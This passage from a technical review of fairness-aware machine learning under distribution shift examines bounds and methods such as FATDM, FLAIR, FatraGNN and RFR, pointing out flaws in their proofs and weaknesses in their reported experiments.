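These areas have no units, so a hospital cannot use them to tell whether the gap on its patients would be 0.02 or 0.20. The published areas also have no measure of spread. But the ranking is consistent, and it held when the experimenters trained and froze the encoder before training a fair classifier on its embeddings. The competing alignment methods match whole populations or match within labels, so the result supports the claim that representations must be matched within cells for a gap to carry over to an unseen domain.

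The held-out rotations, like 30 degrees in the example, are not mixtures of the training rotations, so the exact transfer result does not explain FATDM's success on edema. The translation networks may have made the encoder ignore rotation in general, which is easier than making it ignore the differences between one hospital's patients and another's.

More source domains did not always help. With the total number of training images fixed, both FATDM and pooled training did best with two source rotations and worst with three. Pham and colleagues suggest that an extra source may bring the nearest source closer to the target while making the sources harder to align with each other. However, they also widened the range of angles as they added sources, from 30 degrees to 45 and then 60, so the results don't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

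### FEDORA and FLAIR

Two later methods also assume that a transformation can turn data from any domain into data from any other. *Fairness-Aware Domain Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) splits each image into three parts, which reflect the label, the group and the domain's style. Its method, now known as FEDORA, recombines these parts into synthetic domains and trains the classifier to make the same predictions across them. Some methods for social networks and other graphs likewise generate altered training graphs in place of missing domains.

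Zhao and colleagues criticise FATDM for assuming that the relation between group and label is the same in every domain. This criticism is wrong for equalized odds, because FATDM's theory works within each combination of group and label and lets the sizes of these cells change freely. Pham and colleagues point out that the sizes differ across the age bands in their cardiomegaly data. In Zhao and colleagues' bound, both distance terms compare raw data, so training can reduce only the group disparity in the source domains.

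Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) add between-group matching in *Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously*. Their method, FLAIR, removes the domain's style from each embedding, then rebuilds the embedding as a weighted average of a few typical ones. A penalty makes both groups use each typical embedding equally often. On rotated images of red and green digits, with colour as the group, FLAIR's average demographic parity gap was 0.157, compared with 0.165 for FATDM and 0.221 for ordinary training. Accuracy was about 92% for FLAIR and FATDM, and 96.6% for ordinary training.

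Another experiment used records of police stops in New York. The domains were the boroughs, the groups were men and women, and the label was whether the police frisked the person. With Queens held out, the parity gap was 0.03 for FLAIR, 0.05 for FATDM and 0.11 for ordinary training. With Brooklyn held out, FATDM's gap was slightly smaller than FLAIR's, at 0.09 against 0.10. Differences this small are within the spread between runs. All three methods were only about 58% to 63% accurate in both boroughs.

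### A bound for more than two groups

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization*, object that Pham and colleagues' fairness bound covers only two labels and two groups and compares only mean scores. The first objection is correct for the bound as published, although Pham and colleagues say their results extend to more labels and groups.

The second is weaker than it looks, because the same proof also applies to approval rates. The Jensen-Shannon distance limits the change in the mean of anything between 0 and 1, including a decision coded as 0 or 1, and the mean of those decisions is the approval rate. This holds even though close mean scores can go with very different approval rates, as in the earlier threshold example.

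Lian and colleagues base their own bound on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Their gap averages the difference between groups over all labels and all pairs of groups, so with two labels it is half of the summed version. The bound is

target gap ≤ R × √(2 I_G) + 2 × A + R × √(2 I_D)

I_G is the information a prediction carries about a person's group, among people with the same label in the same domain. I_D is the information it carries about the domain, among people in the same cell. A is the total variation distance between the target's inputs and the pooled source inputs, averaged over all cells. Training can reduce I_G and I_D but not A. Pooling helps when the target is a mixture of the sources. For example, in the earlier case of two sources that do not overlap, A is zero if the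 target mixes them in the same proportions as the training data.

The factor R is 1 divided by the product of the number of cells and the rarest cell's share of the data. With four equal cells, R is 1.

### When one cell holds 1% of the data

If the rarest of four cells holds 1% of the data, R is 1 / (4 × 0.01) = 25. To keep the first term of the bound at 0.05 or less, the information I_G must be at most 0.000002, compared with 0.00125 when the cells are equal. Because the information is under a square root, offsetting a factor of 25 in the bound requires 625 times less information.

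Suppose healthy men and healthy women each make up 49% of the data, and men and women with a disease each make up 1%. The next table shows two models for a single domain.

| Model's positive predictions | I_G | Actual gap | First term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of healthy men, 12% of healthy women, equal rates among the sick | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Equal rates among the healthy, 90% of sick men, 50% of sick women | 0.0020 | 0.20 | 1.59 |

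The first model is nearly fair, but the bound only limits its gap to 0.79. For the second model, the bound is above 1, the largest possible gap, so it excludes no possible gap. The second model's actual gap is 20 times as large as the first's, but its mutual information is only about 4 times as large, because mutual information weights people by how common they are. A developer who trains to reduce I_G therefore has little reason to repair a large disparity among the few people who are sick.

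The published bound also fails when groups are spread unevenly across domains. Suppose there are two equally large domains and two groups, with group A making up 99% of the first domain and 1% of the second. Half of each group is positive in both domains, and each combination of group and label has the same inputs in both domains and in the target. A model that predicts positive for everyone in group A and negative for everyone in group B has a gap of 1 everywhere. Each of the four combinations holds 25% of the data, so R is 1. The terms I_D and A are zero and I_G is 0.056, so the bound limits the gap to 0.33.

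The error comes from a step in the proof that weights each domain differently for each cell but applies those weights to the gap as a whole. Weighting each domain by its overall size repairs the proof, provided R is calculated from the smallest share any cell has within any one domain. A cell with 1% of the data overall might make up only 0.2% of one domain, and R would then be 125 instead of 25.

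### From mutual information to distance correlation

Lian and colleagues simplify the problem with the chain rule for information, by which I_D is at most I_G plus the information that predictions carry about the domain among people with the same label. If both terms are zero, predictions for people with the same label have the same distribution in every group and domain. This gives both cell-wise alignment and between-group matching, whereas FATDM only aligns the cells and uses a separate fairness term for the source gap.

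Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, so the method uses distance correlation instead. To calculate it for two sets of embeddings of the same people, a developer tabulates the distances between every pair of people in each set, centres the two tables and measures how closely they agree. The result is between 0 and 1, and with unlimited data it is zero only when the two embeddings are independent. The bound is not expressed in terms of distance correlation, so it motivates the objective but provides no guarantee for the trained model.

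Training has two stages:

1. One network learns to predict each sample's group and another its domain. The developer freezes both and keeps their embeddings.
2. The main encoder and the classifier train together to minimise the objective below.

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × correlation with the group embedding + γ × correlation with the domain embedding

Lian and colleagues calculate the group correlation among samples with the same label and domain, and the domain correlation among samples with the same label. During training, the model receives λ, which sets the balance between accuracy and disparity, as an extra input, so a user can later change that balance without retraining.

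The formula for combining the subsets gives rare labels very little weight. It weights each subset by the square of its share of the data, so a subset with 10 times as many samples counts 100 times as much, even though the bound depends on the smallest cell. Small batches also make the distance correlation hard to estimate. On the text data, a batch of 8 comments spread over three labels and two training domains averages between one and two comments per subset. With only two samples, the distance correlation is exactly 1 whenever their embeddings differ, regardless of what the embeddings contain. If training calculates the correlation batch by batch, as is usual, its estimates on this dataset must be very noisy.

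### Results on faces and online comments

The experiments used three datasets with more labels and groups than the X-ray tests:

| Dataset | Label | Groups | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | Hair colour (3) | Perceived gender and age combined (4) | Wavy or straight hair | Bangs |
| AffectNet, photographs of faces | Facial expression (7) | Perceived race (4) | Perceived ages 30–49, 50–69, 70 and over | Ages 0–9 |
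| Jigsaw, online comments | Level of toxicity (3) | Gender terms in the comment (3) | Obscenity, insults | Identity attacks |

Each dataset also had a separate validation domain for tuning γ, so the method needs labelled data from one more domain than it trains on. The next table gives accuracy followed by the equalized odds gap on the test domain, both in percent and averaged over three runs.

| Method | CelebA | AffectNet | Jigsaw |
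|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.8, 14.2 | 62.8, 15.0 | 82.4, 17.8 |
| Domain term only | 89.6, 13.5 | 69.8, 15.2 | 87.4, 18.8 |
| Group term only | 79.4, 13.8 | 59.4, 14.8 | 81.4, 15.5 |
| FATDM | 85.4, 10.9 | 65.6, 9.8 | 85.7, 12.3 |
| FEDORA | 85.7, 10.6 | 65.8, 10.2 | 84.4, 12.6 |
| Both terms, raw group and domain labels | 84.3, 11.8 | 64.5, 10.8 | 84.6, 12.4 |
| Both terms, learned embeddings | 88.7, 8.2 | 68.9, 8.4 | 86.3, 9.7 |

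Neither term alone changed the gap much. On AffectNet, the group term reduced it by 0.2 points and the domain term raised it by 0.2, but together they reduced it by 6.6. This is what the bounds predict, since a small gap at the source helps little if the embeddings then move, and stable embeddings preserve any existing gap. The result is some of the clearest evidence that aligning domains helps reduce the gap, because the fairness term accounted for most of the reduction in several earlier experiments.

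The advantage over FATDM comes instead from the learned group and domain embeddings, which the theory does not require. The mutual information in the bound involves the group and domain labels themselves, and the version that used those labels directly had a slightly larger gap than FATDM on all three datasets. Lian and colleagues argue that the embeddings capture similarities between people that a category label misses.

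The choice of dependence measure also had a large effect. Estimating mutual information directly with a neural network gave gaps of 13.8, 14.4 and 15.7, not much better than ordinary training. The network estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, and reducing that bound does not necessarily reduce the mutual information itself. A kernel-based measure gave gaps of 8.4, 8.6 and 10.2, within the spread of the results for distance correlation.

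The comparison with ordinary training somewhat favors methods with an adjustable balance, because Lian and colleagues tried many settings of each on the test domain and kept the one closest to the ideal of high accuracy and no gap. A developer facing an unseen domain could not do this. The comparison with FATDM and FEDORA is fairer, because both had adjustable settings, as did the full method. When the test domain was people aged 70 and over instead of young children, the gap was 6.0 for the full method, 7.5 for FATDM and 8.5 for FEDORA, with spreads of about one point.

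Lian and colleagues divided the AffectNet training ages into two, three or five bands and got gaps of 8.8, 8.4 and 8.1. These differences are also within the spread. They do not contradict the X-ray result about extra sources, because more bands only divide the same range of ages more finely, while Pham and colleagues added new angles.

### Assuming a limit on the shift

All of these bounds still contain a distance from the target that nobody can measure in advance. Chen and colleagues replace this distance with a limit, assumed by the developer for each group, on how far that group's data might shift. The developer then calculates the largest gap between groups that a fixed model could have within those limits.

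For demographic parity, they measure the shift by how much more or less common each kind of applicant becomes within a group. If a kind becomes 20% more common, its weight is 1.2. When the variance of these weights is at most V₀ in one group and V₁ in the other,

target gap ≤ source gap + √(a₀(1 − a₀)V₀) + √(a₁(1 − a₁)V₁)

where a₀ and a₁ are the groups' approval rates at the source. (This is for the plain difference between two groups. Under Chen and colleagues' own definition, the added terms double along with the gap.) They state the result for covariate shift, but it holds more widely, because approval rates depend only on the inputs and not on the true labels.

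Suppose a lender approves 45% of men and 40% of women. Half of the applicants in each group are of types that are 20% more common in the new region, and the other half are of types that are 20% less common there. The variance is 0.04, and the limit on the gap is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25. Approval rates near 50% give the loosest limits.

When only base rates change, the formula is simpler. For each group, it multiplies the assumed change in the base rate by the difference between the true and false positive rates, then adds the two results. In the earlier lending example, the true and false positive rates were 80% and 10%, and one group's base rate fell by 20 points. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is exactly how much the parity gap rose. If both groups' base rates fall together, the formula still adds the two changes, although the actual gap may not grow at all. A model that separates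 good and bad risks better has a larger difference between its true and false positive rates, so it is more exposed to changes in base rates.

Chen and colleagues compared these limits with real changes in about 1.6 million US census records, using models that predict income and treating men and women as the groups. Between states, the inputs had shifted far more than the labels, so they applied the first formula. Its limits on the parity gap were useful for only some of the decision thresholds they tried. Between 2014 and 2018 within states, the labels had shifted more, and the second formula overestimated the change in the gap but gave the right order of magnitude. They could test which formula suited each shift because they had data from both sides of it, which a developer with an unseen target does not have. When both kinds of shift occur together, adding the two limits is not valid without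 further information.

An auditor can also set the limit as a Wasserstein distance between source and target scores. For yes-or-no decisions, the worst-case shift moves the scores closest to the threshold first. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, the lender approves 40% of women, and 30% of women score between 0.50 and 0.52, spread evenly. Moving that 30% just below the threshold changes their scores by 0.01 on average, or 0.003 averaged over all women. A limit of 0.003 therefore allows the approval rate to fall from 40% to 10%. If every approved woman instead scored at least 0.60, the same limit would let the rate fall by at most 3 percentage points. The auditor can tell which case applies by counting the source scores near the threshold.

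An assumed limit also lets the developer work backwards from an acceptable gap. If the lender's parity gap is zero at the source and must stay below 0.10, then 0.7 times the total change in the two base rates must stay below 0.10, so each can change by about 7 percentage points. People who know the region can discuss whether repayment rates could change that much, but few could estimate a Jensen-Shannon distance between two sets of loan applications.

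The developer must still judge how far base rates in the new region might differ from those in the sources. The differences between the sources are a good guide only if the new region resembles the old ones. A region where the main employer has just closed may fall outside any limit based on past data. The limit is hardest to choose for a small group, because the sources contain few of its members and so give poor estimates of how much its base rate varies.

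## Social, court and credit networks: graph encoders tested on new graphs

The methods described so far treat each person as a separate record. In a social network, a model can also use the records of a person's contacts, so a shift can come from changes in the links between people as well as in their own records. *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to recommend jobs on a social network in one state and is then used in another. In the second state, people are more likely to have contacts of their own race, and the racial groups differ more in their other features. The model can then tell the groups apart more easily, and it may recommend low-paid jobs mainly to one of them.

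The FatraGNN method trains on one graph, a set of nodes (people) and edges (the links between them). It needs no data from the graphs developers later use it on. Like FATDM, it aligns embeddings cell by cell, but it generates its own shifted data instead of using several training domains.

### How averaging over neighbours exposes the group

A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. The version that Li and colleagues analyse averages each feature over a node and its neighbours, then encodes the result.

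Suppose a feature averages 1 in group A and 0 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If a person in group A has four neighbours, three of them also in A, averaging the feature over all five people gives about 0.8. A person in group B with three of four neighbours in B gets about 0.2. The gap between the groups shrinks from 1 to about 0.6, but averaging over five people also cuts the standard deviation to about 0.45. If the feature follows a normal distribution and the groups are the same size, the best guess of a person's group from this feature is right 75% of the time after averaging, up from 69%.

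Earlier studies measured this risk by sensitive homophily, the average share of a neighbourhood that belongs to the node's own group. Li and colleagues point out that low homophily can expose the group too. If only one-fifth of each neighbourhood shares the person's group, the averages are about 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, which are just as far apart. They therefore define the sensitive balance degree of a node as

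|share of the neighbourhood in the node's own group − share in the other group|

For the person with four neighbours, the balance degree is |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6. Someone with three neighbours, one of whom shares their group, has a neighbourhood with two people from each group, counting themselves, so their balance degree is 0. Despite the name, a higher number means less balance. A graph's balance degree is the average over its nodes, which can hide unusual neighbourhoods. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) treats neighbourhood mixes that are rare in the training data as a distribution shift.

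Theorem 3.5 in Li and colleagues' paper states that the distance between the groups' averaged features depends on the balance degree multiplied by the difference between the groups' feature means. This works when the groups have mirror-image neighbourhoods, but it fails for a small minority that mixes freely with everyone else. Suppose each person's neighbourhood, counting that person, is 90% majority and 10% minority. The balance degree is 0.8 for everyone, yet both groups average over the same mix, so the averaged features do not reveal the group. The error in the proof is that it averages the shares over both groups. A better measure would be the majority's share of majority neighbourhoods minus its share of minority neighbourhoods, which is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 here and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first example.

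### Nearest nodes and mean scores

Theorem 3.6 limits the equalized odds gap on a single graph. For each true label y, let η_y be the largest distance from a node in one group to the nearest node in the other, measured on the averaged features. If the encoder and classifier have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, then

equalized odds gap ≤ L₁ × L₂ × (η₀ + η₁) / 2

This gap averages the two labels. Theorem 3.8 compares the training graph with a test graph:

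test gap ≤ training gap + L₂ × (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄)

Each of the four group-label cells has its own ε, which is the largest distance from any test node's embedding to that of the nearest training node in the same cell. This nearest-node distance does not limit the change in the mean score, although the result looks like the Wasserstein-1 bound.

Suppose that among people who would repay a loan, half of each group's training embeddings are at 0 and half at 1, and that the score equals the embedding. Both groups then have a mean score of 0.5. In the test graph, all the men are at 1 and all the women at 0. Every test embedding matches a training embedding, so ε is zero in both cells. But the mean score is now 1 for men and 0 for women, a difference of 1. If the cells for people who would default have no gap and do not change, the equalized odds gap has grown from 0 to 0.5, although the theorem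 implies that it cannot grow.

The error is in an averaging step. The proof assigns each test node to a nearby training node, averages the scores of the test nodes assigned to each training node, and gives all of these averages equal weight. The result equals the test graph's mean score only if every training node is assigned the same nonzero number of test nodes. In the example, no men are assigned to the training nodes at 0.

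The theorem would hold if it assumed an even assignment in which every test node is within ε of its training node. The Wasserstein-1 distance needs no such assumption because it already requires an even assignment. Half of the men must move by 1, so their Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.5, which equals the change in their mean score. Measuring the nearest-node distance in both directions would not be enough, because if 1% of the men were at 0 and 99% at 1, both distances would still be zero but the mean score would change by 0.49.

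The proof of Theorem 3.6 contains the same step. Li and colleagues explain that they want sufficient conditions for fairness on the test graph, not a tight bound, but small nearest-node distances are not sufficient without the added assumption. A single unusual test node among thousands can also make the distance ε far too large while hardly changing the mean.

Both bounds also depend on the Lipschitz constants, which FatraGNN's training neither measures nor limits. *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (2025) constrains the Lipschitz constant, aiming to make adversarial fairness training on graphs more stable.

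Li and colleagues also argue that matching the cells limits changes in the demographic parity gap, but they overlook that a shift in base rates can change the gap even when every cell stays the same.

### Generating graphs with more bias

FatraGNN has three modules. The first reduces disparity on the training graph by training the encoder against a discriminator that predicts each node's group, alongside the usual prediction loss. The discriminator does not receive the true label, so this training matches the groups' embeddings overall, which targets demographic parity. Theorem 3.8 instead supports reducing the equalized odds gap, which overall matching can widen.

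The second module makes altered copies of the training graph. Before training, the developer creates a set of new edge patterns by removing edges between groups and adding the same number within groups, or the reverse. The aim is to raise the balance degree. During training, a new pattern comes into use every 10 epochs, and a small network called the feature generator changes the nodes' features. The generator trains to maximise

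equalized odds gap on the altered graph − τ × squared change in the features

where τ sets the penalty for departing from the real features. Each altered node keeps its original group and true label, so the developer knows every node's cell without collecting new data.

The third module aligns the training graph with the altered one. For each of the four cells, it averages the cosine similarity between every training embedding and every altered embedding. The encoder processes both graphs and is trained to increase the sum of the four averages.

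Li and colleagues reason that a model that stays fair on heavily biased graphs should also stay fair on real test graphs, which usually have less bias. But the kind of bias matters as well as the amount. If the generator exaggerates an income gap between the groups, the encoder learns nothing about a region where the groups differ in education. The developer also cannot control the distance from the generated graphs to the real test graph, just as they cannot control the target-distance term in Pham and colleagues' bound.

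They also argue that sharing one encoder restrains the generator, because a single encoder cannot give similar embeddings to very different features. Alignment would then implicitly keep the generated features close to the originals and preserve the ones that determine the label. But an encoder that ignores a feature gives the same embedding whatever that feature's value. The alignment loss trains only the encoder, and only the penalty τ directly restrains the generator. If the encoder learns to ignore one altered feature, the generator must alter another to widen the gap, so alignment could just as easily push the generated data further from the real data.

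Their evidence comes from records of defendants on bail. During training, the groups' generated features moved further apart and the equalized odds gap on the generated graph grew, but accuracy hardly fell, from which they conclude that the important features survived. But accuracy here means agreement with the copied labels, so it does not show that a real person with the altered features and links would have the same label.

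### Cosine similarity and collapsed embeddings

Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors. The embeddings (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a similarity of 1, the maximum, although they are 9 units apart. A classifier that thresholds the first coordinate at 5 gives them opposite predictions. Perfect alignment by this measure can therefore leave both ε and the Wasserstein-1 distance large. Scaling every embedding to length 1 before it reaches the classifier would fix this, because the angle would then determine the distance.

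Averaging over all pairs can also give mismatched embeddings a better score than a perfect match. Suppose half of a cell's training embeddings point along (1, 0) and the other half along (0, 1). If the generated embeddings have the same distribution, half of the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have a similarity of 0, for an average of 0.5. If all the generated embeddings instead point along (1, 1), every pair has a similarity of about 0.71, so the average is higher.

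A cell can reach the maximum of 1 only if all of its training and generated embeddings point in one direction. The classifier may still work after such a collapse, since the prediction loss keeps the two labels apart. But the embeddings' directions no longer distinguish nodes within a cell, and real test embeddings may not point the same way as the generated ones. Comparing each training node only with its own altered copy could avoid the pressure to collapse. FATDM similarly compares each image with its translations.

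Li and colleagues used this similarity to check the alignment between their training graph and four real test graphs of bail defendants. Out of a maximum total of 4, or 1 for each cell, FatraGNN scored 3.89, 3.88, 3.81 and 3.86. Without the generation and alignment modules, it scored 3.85, 3.85, 3.73 and 3.83. The modules raised the average similarity within a cell only from about 0.954 to 0.965. Such high values do not necessarily mean a good match, because the average could be 0.97 even if a quarter of the pairs in a cell had opposite predictions, as long as those pairs had a similarity of about 0.88.

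### Results on Bail, Credit and Pokec

The experiments used three real datasets:

- Bail contains defendants released on bail, with race as the group. The researchers split it into communities, trained on one of 4,686 people (B0) and tested on four others.
- Credit contains credit card clients, with age as the group and high or low credit risk as the label. They split it in the same way and trained on a community of 4,184 people (C0).
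- Pokec is a Slovak social network, with region as the group and the user's field of work as the label. They trained on users from one set of provinces (Pokec-z) and tested on users from another (Pokec-n).

Bail and Credit link people with similar records, not people who know each other. The next table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The ordinary model is a standard graph neural network with no fairness term.

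| Test graph | People | Accuracy, ordinary → FatraGNN | Equalized odds gap, ordinary | Smallest gap of any other method | Gap, FatraGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail B1 | 2,214 | 72.93 → 74.59 | 10.19 | 2.63 (RFR) | 2.38 |
| Bail B2 | 2,395 | 69.88 → 70.46 | 8.68 | 2.64 (RFR) | 0.43 |
| Bail B3 | 1,536 | 68.56 → 71.65 | 14.15 | 3.08 (EDITS) | 2.43 |
| Bail B4 | 1,193 | 69.43 → 72.59 | 8.74 | 2.57 (NIFTY) | 2.45 |
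| Credit C1 | 2,541 | 76.69 → 77.31 | 6.31 | 0.85 (FairVGNN) | 0.71 |
| Credit C2 | 3,796 | 75.42 → 77.12 | 7.35 | 2.34 (NIFTY) | 0.95 |
| Credit C3 | 2,068 | 70.31 → 71.81 | 9.71 | 1.87 (EDITS) | 0.81 |
| Credit C4 | 3,420 | 70.89 → 72.15 | 8.16 | 2.18 (NIFTY) | 1.16 |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 54.83 → 62.00 | 6.37 | 3.41 (RFR) | 1.43 |

EDITS, NIFTY and FairVGNN are graph fairness methods that assume the data do not shift. RFR, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, is designed for shifts but not for graphs. FatraGNN had the smallest equalized odds gap on all nine test graphs. It also had the highest accuracy on every graph except C1 and the smallest parity gap on every graph except B3.

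Some of the margins are too small to mean much. On B1, FatraGNN's gap of 2.38 is 0.25 points below RFR's, but its published spread over the five runs is 3.19. On Pokec-n the margin is about 2 points and the spread is 2.68. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) found that the underlying network, the rule for stopping training and the fairness method all had a large effect on results.

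The published spreads also contain errors. On B2, the five gaps average 0.43, so their standard deviation can be at most 0.96 (when four of them are zero), but the table gives 1.14. On B4, the maximum is 5.48 and the table gives 6.67. The table's caption calls these figures standard deviations, while the text calls them variances. If they are variances, the B4 figure is possible, but the B2 figure is still too high. NIFTY has the same spreads on all four Bail graphs, 4.54 for the parity gap and 2.8 for the equalized odds gap, even though its average gaps differ by whole percentage points, which suggests a copying mistake. The researchers have published their code, BUPT-GAMMA's *FatraGNN*, with training commands for each dataset, so others can rerun the experiments.

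The Credit results raise a different concern, which is that FatraGNN may give nearly everyone the same prediction. About 22% of clients in the full Credit dataset default, so predicting no default for everyone would be about 78% accurate. FatraGNN's accuracy on C1 and C2 is about 77%, though these communities may have different default rates from the full dataset. If a model were right about 77% of the people in each cell and its errors fell at random, its average gap on a graph the size of C1 would be about 1.9 points, even with four equally large cells. FatraGNN's gap there is 0.71 points. Giving nearly everyone the same prediction would produce a gap that small, but the published results do not include the share of positive predictions, which would show whether this happened.

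Because poor predictions can make a model look fair, Li and colleagues varied the settings of each fairness method and plotted accuracy against the equalized odds gap. FatraGNN had the better trade-off, and testing many settings makes it less likely that this was due to one lucky choice. But high accuracy doesn't rule out uniform predictions when most people have the same label.

### Tests of the balance theory and the modules

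Li and colleagues tested the effect of neighbourhoods by altering the edges of B1 to make thirty test graphs with average balance degrees from 0 to 0.6, and did the same with B2. Most models had their smallest gaps when neighbourhoods were nearly balanced, and the gaps grew as the balance degree rose, which supports the paper's account of how neighbour averaging affects disparity. Most competing models also became more accurate as people had more neighbours from their own group. People in the same group tended to share a label, so the links that expose a person's group can also help predict the label.

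The theory's other factor, the difference between the groups' feature means, predicts the gap less reliably. In B3 this difference is 0.03, compared with 0.17 in the training graph, yet the ordinary network's gap is larger on B3 than on any other test graph. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit. In Credit, the feature difference grows steadily from C1 to C4, and the gaps mostly grow with it.

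Removing either the generation module or the alignment module made FatraGNN perform about equally badly. This is expected, because the prediction loss uses only the training graph, so without alignment the generated graphs have no effect on the encoder. Keeping the generated features but leaving the edges unchanged worked better than removing either module, but did poorly on test graphs with different neighbourhoods. Removing the adversarial module also led to larger gaps.

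These comparisons show that the generated graphs help, but they do not isolate the benefit of aligning embeddings. The ablations do not include a version that trains the classifier directly on the generated graphs, with their copied labels and without alignment.

### RFR, which changes the weights

Robust fairness regularization (RFR) does not align embeddings, yet it had the second-smallest equalized odds gap on three of the nine graphs. On B1, its reduction in that gap relative to the ordinary network was 97% as large as FatraGNN's. The comparison may understate what RFR can do, because RFR trains for demographic parity rather than equalized odds, and Li and colleagues do not list it among the competing methods they say they tuned carefully.

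To justify RFR, Jiang and colleagues first treat a shift as the smallest total movement of individual source samples that turns the source distribution into the target distribution. They then argue that some change in the model's weights would have the same effect on the average loss as moving the samples.

For each group separately, RFR therefore looks for the weight change, up to a chosen size ρ, that most increases the group's mean prediction on the source data. An exact search would be slow, so it estimates this change from the gradient. Each update then takes two forward and two backward passes through the network. The full objective is

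prediction loss + λ × (source parity gap + largest increase for group 0 + largest increase for group 1)

The formula only has to include increases in the mean because predictions respond almost linearly to small weight changes, so reversing a change that raises the mean lowers it by about the same amount.

The argument does not determine how large ρ should be. Some weight change may affect the average loss as moving from Michigan to California does, but it need not be smaller than ρ. Even if it matches the average loss, it might not match the predictions for each group. A developer would also find ρ harder to judge than the limits on base rates that Chen and colleagues assume.

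In Jiang and colleagues' own tests on census data, RFR did well but did not always have the smallest gap. The next table gives the demographic parity gap, in percentage points, of models that predict income, with accuracy in brackets.

| Method | 2016 → 2018 | Michigan → California |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.26 (77.75%) | 5.22 (75.62%) |
| Penalty on the source gap only | 2.09 (77.74%) | 2.88 (75.52%) |
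| Adversarial training | 2.41 (75.94%) | 1.04 (73.38%) |
| RFR | 1.36 (77.49%) | 1.35 (74.63%) |

The penalty on weight changes reduced the gap further than the source penalty alone in both tests, but slightly lowered accuracy. On Adult, RFR lost its advantage under the strongest artificial shift, where its parity gap was 1.75 points, compared with 1.28 for adversarial training. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the gradient approximation, which works best for mild shifts.

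### Later work on graphs

In *AuCoGNN*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), all five of whom also worked on FatraGNN, write that the earlier method has difficulty generating realistic graphs and does not handle the differences between groups well. Their new method automates the graph generation and replaces the alignment module with a contrastive one. Contrastive training normally pulls similar examples together and pushes different ones apart, but the paper's abstract reverses the two, apparently by mistake.

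Pushing the four cells apart would prevent them from all ending up in the same direction, but it would not prevent a collapse within each cell. It could also make the group easier to recognise, because women who would repay and men who would repay belong to different cells. Separating them would work against the adversarial module, which is meant to make the groups indistinguishable.

In *DANCE*, a different team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), also create artificial graphs that are difficult for the model, but they try to keep them unbiased, whereas FatraGNN is designed to increase the bias. They also blend existing embeddings to create new ones (Mixup) and give priority to smaller groups. Their alignment objective focuses on pairs of examples from the same group that training pushes apart. If the two examples have different true labels, the encoder must separate them using information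 other than group membership.

FatraGNN needs the group label of every training node, which privacy rules may make unavailable. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to reduce disparity without these labels. They examined the gradients of misclassified nodes, which indicate how training would adjust the model to correct each error. On a graph of German credit applicants, the gradients of the two groups hardly overlapped, so a node's gradient was a good indication of its group. Their method uses such differences to give some training examples more weight. On Pokec-z, the graph on which Li and colleagues trained FatraGNN, the groups' gradients overlapped completely, so a developer there would have little to use in place of the missing labels.

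## Face images: distribution matching compared with consistency training

FatraGNN copies each person's label onto an altered graph, although someone with different links might have a different label. Photographs are easier to alter without changing the label. A face tilted by ten degrees still shows the same person, so a model's prediction should not change. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, use this fact to keep the gap between groups small when a model moves from one image collection to another. They also tried matching the embeddings of the two collections, with adversarial training and with MMD, and report that matching transferred both accuracy and fairness less effectively than consistency training. As in Stan and Rostami's setting, the developer knows the group of each target sample but not its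 label.

### When a fair model stays fair

An and colleagues treat each image as generated from its label, its group, and nuisance factors, such as lighting, that are irrelevant to the label. Only the distribution of these factors changes between domains. In a subpopulation shift, every factor keeps the same range of values but the proportions change, for example when more photographs are dark. In a domain shift, at least one nuisance factor takes values that never occurred in the source, such as a new type of camera.

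For subpopulation shifts, the equalized odds gap provably stays at zero if, within each true label, the model treats the groups alike at every value of the nuisance factor. Treating them alike on average is not enough. For example, a model might make 10 percentage points more errors on red objects than on yellow ones when the objects are small, and 10 points fewer when they are large. The gap is then zero if small and large objects are equally common, but 8 points if 90% of the target objects are large.

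The proof also assumes that the factors are independent, but the stated result omits this assumption. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of well-lit faces and 25% of poorly lit ones, whatever the person's race. If 80% of the target photographs of Black people are poorly lit, compared with 20% of the photographs of white people, the error rate is 21% for Black people and 9% for white people, a gap of 12 points caused by the difference in lighting.

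There is no such guarantee for domain shifts, because the source data do not constrain how the model treats values it has never seen.

### How labels spread within a cell

The remedy assumes intra-group expansion within each group-label cell, such as all the images of Black women from both collections. Two images in a cell are neighbours if permitted alterations can make them nearly identical. Intra-group expansion means that any small set of images in a cell has neighbours that fill a part of the cell several times larger than the set. If this holds and no image belongs to two cells, labels can spread from source images to target images through chains of neighbours without leaving the cell.

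Expansion also helps to correct mistakes. If a model is wrong about 5% of the images in a cell, and those images and their neighbours together make up 20% of the cell, then the model is right about the neighbours, which are the other 15%. If it must give neighbours the same answer while changing as few predictions as possible, it will tend to correct the 5%.

The sufficient condition for a small gap involves a teacher, which is an existing classifier that is wrong about less than a third of each cell. A new model learns to agree with the teacher on most images and to keep its predictions stable when the images are altered. Then

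equalized odds gap ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × R)

- γ is the largest difference between the teacher's error rates in any two cells.
- μ is the largest share of a cell on which the new model may disagree with the teacher. It cannot exceed the teacher's lowest error rate in any cell.
- R is the largest share of a cell in which some permitted alteration changes the new model's prediction.
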